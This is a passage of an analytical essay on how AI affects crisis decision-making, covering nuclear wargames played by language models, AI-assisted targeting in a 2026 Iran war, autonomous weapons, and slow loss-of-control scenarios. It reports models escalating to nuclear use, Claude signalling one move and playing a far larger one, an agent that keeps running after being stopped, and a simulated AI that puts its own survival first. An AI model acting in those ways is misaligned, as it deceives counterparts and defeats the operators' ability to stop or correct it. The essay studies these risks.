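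A language model might still imitate haste because it has learned from human accounts of crises, and a prompt about closing windows of opportunity may draw out the reasoning that usually accompanies them. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2's self-assessment listed time pressure and the threat to its survival as possible sources of bias towards worst-case interpretations. Payne's figures for forecasting errors combine games with and without deadlines, so they cannot show whether deadlines made its thinking worse.

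### Deadlines mixed with higher stakes

Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes:

| Scenario | Deadline | What the prompt puts at stake | GPT-5.2's highest actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | The trust of allies | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | Rank among the powers | 175–450 |
| Resource race | 15 turns | Mineral deposits, winner takes all | 450–725 |
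| Standoff | 12 turns | A strategic territory | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | The government's existence | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | The nation's existence | 950–1,000 |

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of a scenario. He argues that the scenarios' details probably did not cause the change, because each model behaved consistently across them. The resource race is the best evidence for this, since its stakes were economic and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both its games. The first-strike scenario is weaker evidence. Its prompt included the advice that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and a model that follows this advice on turn 4 or 5 of 15 is hardly reacting to the last turn.

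Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in these, although it was told in the prompt that survival depended on striking first. These rounds are close to the comparison needed, but Payne does not say how many were played.

Even in the open-ended games, the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. Two games lasted that long. In one, Claude described its position against GPT-5.2 as catastrophic in its reasoning. On turn 40 it signalled a move worth 175, played 850 and won. In the other, one copy of GPT-5.2 was slightly behind the other at the end and did nothing drastic. So a last turn may have prompted Claude to gamble even without a deadline in the scenario, but it was not enough on its own for GPT-5.2, which may also need the prompt to say that being behind on that turn means losing everything.

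The sample is small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have been deadline games about 3 per cent of the time. The result for nuclear use is stronger, because chance would produce a split as extreme as one of six against eight of eight about 0.3 per cent of the time. Both calculations treat the games as independent and make no adjustment for the other patterns Payne could have noticed. He says that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to establish all the findings with statistical confidence.

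### Rules that reward winning

Payne's scoring gives territory to whoever escalates further and nothing for keeping the peace. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical online post, argues that aggression was therefore associated with winning. It adds that accidents could only make an action more violent, and that they affected 18 of the 21 games. Some of the nuclear use in Payne's totals may therefore be accidental. This weakens the 95 per cent headline figure more than it weakens the difference between GPT-5.2's two kinds of game, which had the same rules.

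Payne partly answers the charge that the models had no reason to avoid nuclear war. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay about the study, he writes that the models had been reminded how devastating it would be. But a reminder doesn't change the score, so in the two-turn example it would matter only if it made the model treat the disaster as worse than −20.

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came closest to repeating Payne's study. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models set their own goals and made free-form moves instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations, and avoided it again when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear when Red received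 an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the goals or the free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's results. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a single model, varying both the goals and the move format. That experiment would be much more useful if it also compared versions with and without a deadline, because a last turn should matter little to a player that has no goal to achieve by then.

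### Wording and older models

An online discussion thread posted by nick238 quotes a complaint about the prompt in the deadline version of Payne's code. The prompt told the models that nuclear options "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". If the open-ended version lacked this line, the wording could explain part of the deadline effect.

Payne replies to a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models to act out history. He argues that a recognisable setting lets models draw on what they have learned, that each model played both states, and that the three behaved very differently with the same materials. This is a good answer to the idea that the prompt dictated everything, but it doesn't rule out that one sentence in the prompt pushed all three models to escalate, or that GPT-5.2 was especially sensitive to it.

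Wording can affect whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine would play when the same decision was a move in an academic game. The study gives every model the same history of escalation up to round 10 and changes only the language of the prompt. The rest of the paper's title recommends asking in Japanese. To test deadlines in the same way, an experimenter could freeze a game at turn 11, tell half the models that turn 12 is the last, and compare the two groups' next moves.

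Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested. *Trigger-Happy AI?* points out that Claude Sonnet 4 was already out of date, because Anthropic had released its successor months before GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash appeared. Payne expected the models to be replaced and asked for later work to check whether the patterns persist. His figures describe the versions he tested, and there is no reason to expect another model to escalate at the same rate. The incentive in the two-turn example does not depend on the model version, though a newer model may weigh the disaster differently.

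### Models compared with people

Payne's study had no human players, so it cannot show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a wargame of a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against a Russia run by ChatGPT. The people and the model had different roles, so the game does not show how either would have acted in the other's place.

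Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research centre, draws on both language-model simulations and tabletop exercises with people. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of wars between the United States and China, including one over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from human games. Nuclear weapons tended to be used when one side was about to lose the conventional war, rather than when its survival was in danger, and their use usually stayed limited. The tabletop exercises led to similar conclusions, though this agreement is less impressive because the model had been given findings from human games. Still, it suggests that approaching defeat can lead to nuclear use without an announced deadline, which fits the idea that having no later chance to act matters more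 than the time limit itself.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They think the models escalate partly because published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. They are right that Payne's rates of nuclear use are not reliable evidence about presidents. But the logic of a last turn follows from the payoffs, so it applies to any player, human or model, who can see them.

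### Last chances in human experiments

Time pressure made human negotiators concede more, whereas Payne's models never conceded anything. The rules can explain much of this difference. In most bargaining experiments both sides gain from a deal, but the prompt for Payne's resource race said that there was no partial victory. Suppose the player in the two-turn example could also settle on the last turn, for a payoff of 5. Settling would then be better than escalating, which is worth 4, and the same deadline would produce an agreement. Whether a deadline leads to compromise or attack may therefore depend largely on whether the losing side can still get something by agreeing.

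Payne's games also complement Charles Hermann's experiment with naval petty officers. Hermann varied how long players had to think, but he introduced the test situation in the last period of every run, so the end of the game was always near. Payne varied when the game would end and kept thinking time the same. Both found changes in behaviour, which suggests that human studies of haste may mix the effect of having less time to think with the effect of being near the end of the game.

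An experiment with people could separate the effect of having little time to think from the effect of having to give a final answer. In the earlier example of an ultimatum, some governments would have ten minutes to reply and others an hour. Half of each group would know that they could reopen the matter in a later period, and half that their answer was final. If the governments with a final answer attacked more often even when they had an hour, extra thinking time would not be enough to restrain them.

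This distinction affects how to make a crisis safer. A simpler briefing or a few more minutes can help a leader who lacks time to think. But a leader who has thought carefully and believes that tomorrow will be too late needs a reason to expect that waiting will not mean losing everything, such as weapons that will survive an attack or a settlement that will still be open the next day.

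## AI crises that leave minutes or hours

Payne's models could reason at the same length before every move, however close the deadline was. Human leaders cannot count on that, and AI may cut the time they have to think in three ways:

| Route | What takes time without AI | What AI removes | Human step that becomes the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster sensing and targeting | Analysts compare images, signals and reports to find a target | Most of the searching and sorting | Checking that the target is what the record says it is |
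| Autonomous weapons | Crews and remote operators report, ask permission and wait | The wait for permission | Leaders finding out what happened and agreeing on a response |
| Cyberattacks and runaway systems | Attackers break into one network after another by hand | The manual work | Someone with authority deciding to disconnect systems |

The evidence on targeting comes from a real war. The evidence on autonomous weapons and runaway systems is mostly wargames and reasoning.

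### A blockade of one port

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame set in a future East Asia, where China, the United States and its allies all have large numbers of autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the game's moves the same year.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system that advised China's commanders, but the carrier was too old-fashioned for this to matter much. American and Japanese ships then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fire without human approval, and China only watched.

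Next, a Chinese AI system sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies went looking for the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and the allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack, the allied fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they might have attacked China's carriers next.

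RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves is consistent with at least two other explanations. The Americans misread a blockade that a machine had designed, and China may have seen little risk in attacking an uncrewed ship and aircraft. Either could have led to the sinking of the submarine even at a human pace. Because there was only one game and no slower version to compare it with, we can't tell how much of the escalation came from speed.

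The game is better evidence about who takes which risks. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in the line of fire, which was roughly the American and Japanese arrangement. It judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's arrangement. But the United States and Japan, the more cautious side, spent the game reacting, while China chose when to escalate. A commander who reads that result could easily decide to hand decisions to machines as well.

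Battlefield conditions also favor autonomy. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, put remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles into a tabletop battle between American and Russian companies. Opponents could easily exploit the weaknesses of the remotely operated vehicles. A distant operator needs a radio link, which adds delay and which an enemy can jam.

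### Fear of losing at machine speed

Burgess Laird, who contributed to RAND's study, argued in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that such weapons could make fighting between the United States and Russia move faster than political decisions, leaving leaders no time to exchange signals or look for a way out. A swarm of drones programmed to exploit every opening might also attack an opponent that had slowed down to invite talks.

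Laird's most worrying argument is that a government expecting a sudden, crippling attack may strike first, like the leaders Davis described, who doubted that they could launch their missiles in time.

Laird also imagined a war in the Baltic region around 2030, in which NATO drones attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO would see this as an ordinary step towards expelling an invasion force. But Russian nuclear forces depend on some of the same radars and command networks, so Moscow might fear that NATO was trying to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could. The argument is plausible but hypothetical, and it depends more on what the drones attack than on how fast they decide, since a slow campaign against the same radars could cause the same fear.

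### A target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Anthropic's language model Claude added a layer of reasoning to Maven, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer. Hudson (2026) reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes.

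*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that before the war, twenty people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. According to DefenseScoop, he added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

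American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. If one person spent ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets, the checks would take 167 hours, so finishing them in a day would require seven people working at any moment. Spending an hour on each target would require 42. A large military can find that many people, so commanders largely determine how long each check lasts by deciding how many reviewers to employ and how many targets to hit.

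The figures do not show how long anyone spent. Planners probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, when they had more time. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators had very little time to review the system's output. He also thought leaders had mistaken the pace of strikes for progress towards victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

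### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while a United Nations mission counted 157 dead. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, the school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it.

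Accounts of the cause differ:

- In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likelier one. Sources told Semafor the same, for an article headed *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts in the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven.
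- An official told CNN, in a report that the television station KEYT carried, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human still made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call* (2026).
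- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November. Most of these accounts could be true at once. An old record could have been wrong, Maven could have passed on the error, and an officer could have approved the strike without noticing it. Palantir could then say that its software had worked as designed, but if the software recommended the school because of a bad record, it still helped cause the strike.

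Haste may explain why nobody caught the outdated record, though not why it was out of date. A short check would probably have been enough. Semafor notes that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the targeting process missed a note identifying the building as a school. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to consult a different source. If the reviewing officer relies on the same old record as Maven, the officer's approval adds almost no assurance, just as a second missile alarm adds none when both sensors share a fault.

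The school also differed from an incoming missile because it would still have been there the next day. The United States had chosen when to start the war, and if surprise required it to hit some targets in the first hours, that was a reason to leave doubtful ones for later.

### Taking a machine's advice

Whether human review works depends partly on how people treat a machine's advice. They may rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice without good reason (algorithm aversion). In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, the cadets were less prone to these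 errors and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

This is limited good news about training. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The experiment compared two kinds of adviser rather than two deadlines, so it can't show whether the cadets would do as well with a target to approve every 86 seconds.

Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 500 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

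Stress can also produce the opposite mistake, in which people reject a machine's correct answer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The European Leadership Network argues that shorter decision time probably magnifies automation bias and hawkishness, but this case suggests that may be true of only some crews.

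Few recent games with AI have tested how well people make decisions under time pressure. NSI's November 2025 game with NATO attachés tested whether an AI system could play a credible Russia in an Arctic crisis, and did not evaluate the attachés' decisions. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes an earlier game that compared an American security council led by AI with a human one in a conflict over Taiwan. The AI council wanted to minimise confrontation, which made the team playing China more aggressive. That team was American, so its reaction may be a poor guide to Beijing's. But the game illustrates how a calm, quick decision can still be a bad one if an opponent takes it for weakness.

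The missing experiment would give AI advice to some groups and not others, and set a short deadline for half the groups in each condition and a long one for the rest. It has become easier to run. Small Wars Journal reports that US Air Force exercises used AI to cut the time for working out the results of moves from hours to minutes. That delay was one of the main drawbacks of the old free-form games. Military Strategy Magazine describes the effect of the US Army's generative AI tools on human thinking and decisions as unexplored.

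### Programs that spread while officials meet

Defenders in cyber and electronic warfare may have to let automated systems act without human approval. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that a defender who waits for approval will respond too late if attackers use automated systems. Even a simple program without AI can spread quickly. In January 2003, the Slammer worm doubled the number of computers it had infected about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

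Suppose a program doubles its reach every d minutes, and officials need T minutes to meet and agree to disconnect the affected networks. While they talk, the number of affected computers grows by a factor of

2^(T/d).

If the program doubles every ten minutes and the meeting takes an hour, 100 infected computers become 6,400. If AI helps the program find new weaknesses twice as fast, so that it doubles every five minutes, they become about 410,000, assuming there are that many left to infect. Shortening the meeting to half an hour would bring the number back to 6,400. The growth is the same whether a hostile state released the program or the program is an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

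The calculation supports letting technicians disconnect networks without asking a minister, because they can reconnect them if the alarm was false. It does not justify automatic retaliation, because a counterattack does not stop copies that are already spreading, and it may hit the wrong country or treat an accident as an attack. Leaders can take days to decide whether to retaliate, unless the program threatens the systems they would need to do it.

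The evidence that this route leads to war is weaker than for the others. In RAND's game, the one cyberattack that opened the fighting had little effect. A program that spread through hospitals or power stations could cause a crisis in Hermann's sense without making war more likely.

### How AI can add time

AI can also give people more time. Before the Iran war, intelligence about a threat took 20 or 30 minutes to reach an aircraft's cockpit. An Air Force general said that AI had reduced this to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. That gives the crew longer to avoid the threat. AI can also give leaders in a capital more time if it detects an attack sooner or prepares options that would otherwise take staff an hour to draft.

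Whether leaders benefit depends on what the opponent does with its own AI. In this invented example, the figures are minutes:

| | Neither side has AI | Only our side has AI | Both sides have AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the opponent's move takes effect | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Analysing the situation and drafting options | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Carrying out the order | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left for leaders to think | 10 | 50 | 10 |

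With AI on both sides, leaders have the same ten minutes as before. They may still be worse off, because their staff have had only five minutes to notice that something is wrong. In the middle column, the 40 extra minutes help leaders only if they spend them thinking. But Cooper said his AI tools were meant to make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", which means using the time saved to act sooner.

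Governments can choose to slow a crisis down. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to do this so that tempers can cool. It is easier when delay does little harm. Delay would have done little harm at Minab, but it could do great harm to a ship with missiles approaching.

### Keeping a human involved

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), his description of the agreement varied. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation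 should be launched without a human being involved".

The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's November report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. That phrase is broader and does not mention military decisions.

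A rule covering any decision would forbid the automatic missile defences that the American and Japanese players switched on in RAND's game, while a rule covering only major operations would allow them. The narrower rule would also allow a drone swarm to sink a patrol boat, which could start a war without being a major operation. Bessent's wording also sets no minimum time for human review. If, as Cooper said, humans made every final decision in the Iran campaign, the strike on Minab would have satisfied the agreement.

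An understanding between leaders not to delegate major attacks to machines is still worth having, because it gives each side grounds to object if the other breaks it. But neither side can easily verify it. Players in RAND's game changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve, and a rival cannot see a software setting from outside. The US-China channel for AI incidents might let one side ask about a suspicious attack, but only if both have time to use it.

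Other remedies aim to improve the quality of review or change when it happens. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that urges them to train people who use military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public maps and have a human look at any mismatches. This seems the most promising response to an error like Minab, because it adds an independent source and takes seconds. Hudson wants a compulsory pause and an independent audit after a strike causes grave civilian harm. Larry Lewis, an expert on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians.

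When machines do act too fast for review, people have to decide beforehand what the machines may do. A RUSI commentary argues that the central question of command is becoming when humans exercise judgement. Leaders could decide in peacetime, for example, that a ship may shoot down incoming missiles automatically but may not fire at whoever launched them.

Automatic pauses can work too. During the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs drove prices down within minutes, a five-second halt in one futures market was enough to stop the fall there. Two armed forces have no authority above them that could impose a pause on both, as the exchange did on all its traders, so each would have to trust that the other's weapons would also stop.

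### Which AI crises resemble a missile warning

A president who receives a missile warning faces a deadline that an enemy has set, may lose the means to respond by waiting, and cannot take back a launch. AI crises share these features to different degrees:

| Situation | Who or what sets the deadline | What waiting may cost | Can leaders undo the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | The attacker | Missile silos, perhaps the command system | No |
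| Choosing targets in an offensive | Mostly one's own commanders | Surprise, and targets that can move | No |
| Attack by autonomous weapons | The attacker | The forces under attack | No, if they strike back |
| Spreading cyberattack or runaway system | The program's rate of spread | More computers | Yes, if they only disconnect |
| AI-assisted attack on nuclear warning or command systems | The attacker | The ability to retaliate | No |

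Only the attack on nuclear systems closely resembles a missile warning in all three respects, and Laird's Baltic example shows how a conventional campaign could accidentally become such an attack. A government can reduce that danger by keeping nuclear systems separate from conventional ones and by having weapons that can survive an attack. An autonomous attack on a fleet is just as urgent for the ships' crews, but a president whose other forces are safe can wait until morning to decide whether to widen the war. Targeting resembles a missile warning in its risk of a false alarm, but not in its deadline. An officer can approve a mistaken strike in seconds based on one bad record, even though nothing outside the officer's own command requires an answer that fast.

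## AI crises that build slowly and stay ambiguous

An AI crisis might also give leaders plenty of time but no deadline for a decision. A rival state could build a lead over many months, with more chips, more researchers and a series of better models, without taking any single step that other states had to answer. Or people could gradually lose control of AI systems by giving them more work and checking less of it.

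Much of the worry about slow, ambiguous AI crises concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as an AI that could perform every intellectual task a person can. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts debate whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race to build it.

### How a threat escapes attention

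Scholars call a slow danger of this kind a creeping crisis. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define it in *Hiding in Plain Sight* as a threat to a society's widely shared values or to life-sustaining systems. In their definition, the threat develops over time and across places, early incidents foreshadow it, attention to it varies, and the authorities do too little about it. Few such threats would meet Brecher's definition of a crisis.

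Boin and colleagues distinguish the growth of a threat from the attention people pay to it. A missile warning brings the two together, but other threats can be serious for years before the death of one well-known person makes them urgent. AIDS killed Americans for years before politicians spoke of it, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. In the Netherlands, experts had long warned about violent drug gangs, yet politicians professed shock and called for an integrated response the day after an assassin killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019.

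People can overlook a growing threat for several reasons. Governments can deal with only so many problems at once. An official may fix a symptom, and everyone relaxes while the cause gets worse. Politicians may avoid a problem that has no known solution, or one that would expose their earlier neglect. A society may also depend on what produces the danger, as it does on the cheap antibiotics that breed resistant bacteria. This last reason is probably the strongest for AI. A company that has cut its staff because AI agents do the work cannot easily switch the agents off for a month while somebody investigates an odd report.

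A creeping crisis is much easier to identify afterwards than at the time. For every slow threat that erupted, several others may have faded, and Boin and colleagues say that researchers still need indicators to recognise the dangerous ones early. They also note that people worry about things without evidence, and that politicians sometimes exaggerate a threat to do what would normally be impossible. Calling AI a creeping crisis today is therefore a prediction.

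### How weak warnings add up

A slow threat may produce many warnings that are all too weak to act on. Suppose officials believe there is a 1 in 100 chance that a widely used AI system is slipping out of its operators' control. Each month brings one odd incident, such as an agent that keeps running after an operator has stopped it. An incident like this is twice as likely if control is slipping as if it is not. With these invented figures, the chance that control is slipping after n incidents is

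2ⁿ / (99 + 2ⁿ).

| Incidents so far | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that control is slipping | 1% | 2% | 7% | 14% | 24% | 56% |

The seventh incident is no stronger evidence than the first, but it raises the chance above 50 per cent. Officials who judge each incident separately, starting from 1 per cent each time, never get above 2 per cent. By contrast, one missile alarm in the earlier example multiplied the odds of an attack by 990.

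When officials should act depends on how bad losing control of the system would be compared with switching it off. If losing control would be 20 times as bad, switching the system off is worthwhile once the chance that something is wrong passes 5 per cent, which happens at the third incident. But there is still a 93 per cent chance then that nothing is wrong, and somebody has to defend an expensive shutdown on those odds.

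The calculation treats the incidents as independent. If one faulty software update caused all seven, they are hardly more informative than a single incident. Officials may therefore have to investigate minor incidents thoroughly to find out how many separate warnings they have received.

### What a turn stands for

Researchers have built several exercises about advanced AI. RAND's "Day After" series puts 10 to 16 people in a meeting, usually as the president's senior national security advisers, and staff at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI have run hundreds of these simulations. In Intelligence Rising, teams play two governments and two technology companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The scenario *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI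 arrives by the end of 2027, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Its team also runs a simulation based on it, which Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*.

| Exercise | Simulated time | Playing time | How the trouble starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | Two turns, about a week apart | Two hours | A deadly cyberattack |
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | Two turns, around a rival's 12-month programme | Two hours | An intelligence report |
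| Intelligence Rising | Two years per turn | Four to five hours per game on average | Side effects of new AI products |
| AI 2027 simulation | A few months per round | 30 minutes per round | AI grows more capable each round |

If a 30-minute round stands for three months, players see in two hours the warnings that officials would receive over a year. The facilitator also leaves out nearly everything else that would compete for officials' attention. Both make a slow-building crisis easier to notice in a game than in a real government.

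Compressing years into turns can also make governments look slower than they are. An Intelligence Rising team gets two policy actions per two-year turn, whereas a real government can do hundreds of things in that time. So a game can show which problems players put first, but it reveals little about how many a government could handle.

Loss of control in Adler's simulation depended partly on hidden information. Adler played the AI, and a roll of the dice determined its values. It would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. The other players, who included a president and a chief of staff, presumably had to infer this from what the AI did as it became more capable.

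### A week without knowing the cause

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, with 50 participants. Players knew at once that they had a crisis, but not who had caused it. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

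Before they knew this, the players found that the best response to each possible cause ruled out the others. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise quickly so that it could not also move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped control, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. In the earlier INS runs with an unidentified attacker, players had to decide whether to strike back or wait. Here China was both a suspect and a possible partner, so players who guessed wrong could lose the help they needed most.

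While players were unsure who was responsible, they looked for steps that would make sense in any case. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But fear of a second attack made them more willing to respond aggressively before they knew who was behind the first.

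Early guesses are risky because leaders tend to stick to their first explanation even when new evidence contradicts it, as McDermott explains in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. A president who had blamed China on the first day might find it hard to ask for China's help on the seventh.

Smith and colleagues' exercise began with a disaster and a meeting to discuss it, so it cannot show whether officials would notice a slower loss of control. The same is true of the ten exercises that Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. An exercise that tested recognition would have to mix the early signs with routine business and record whether anyone called a meeting.

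### A deadline that depends on a definition

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario is closer to the case of a rival's growing lead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. The players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American AI company asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI.

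The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how each defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Others worried more about the technology's safety and were willing to reach an understanding with China, even if that meant giving up some advantage over it.

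The players in a room therefore had the same facts but different deadlines. A government that believed an AI lead could be decisive might rush its own decisions, as leaders did in 1914 when they feared a crippling blow that no weapon of the time could deliver. Rushing would be right if the belief were true, but the players could not quickly check the technical claims behind it.

### Governments that react late

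Each Intelligence Rising game continued until a team could build "radically transformative AI" (AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did) or until the game ended some other way. Governments usually reacted to problems that new products had already caused. Some players on government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies pursued radically transformative AI. AI became the deciding issue in an American presidential election in only a few games, near the end. In some games, governments took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals, which is roughly what Boin and colleagues would expect once a symptom seems under control.

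The game's global stability score typically fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind then attacked to stop the leader from finishing. When the race led to negotiations, they usually failed under time pressure. Even when the teams reached a hasty agreement, one of them often broke it, and cyber or military conflict followed in the closing minutes.

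The slowness of governments in these games is weak evidence about real governments, partly because some of it comes from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. Also, three facilitators who had helped create the game drew the lessons from memory, helped by written records for 17 of the 43 games.

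In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many of the players worked on AI risks or were training to do so. A deadline effect may partly explain this, because a team that waits at the end of a game gives up its chance to win and never sees the benefit of its caution.

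Hurried negotiators in the bargaining experiments conceded more, but these teams had little to gain from a deal if a rival's AI might end their state's independence. The facilitators came to believe from watching the games that a good outcome often requires an earlier agreement that states with opposing systems will keep their autonomy, whoever succeeds first. The side that is behind would then have something to lose by attacking.

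### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the fear of such attacks to keep the peace, an idea they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are fairly easy to attack.

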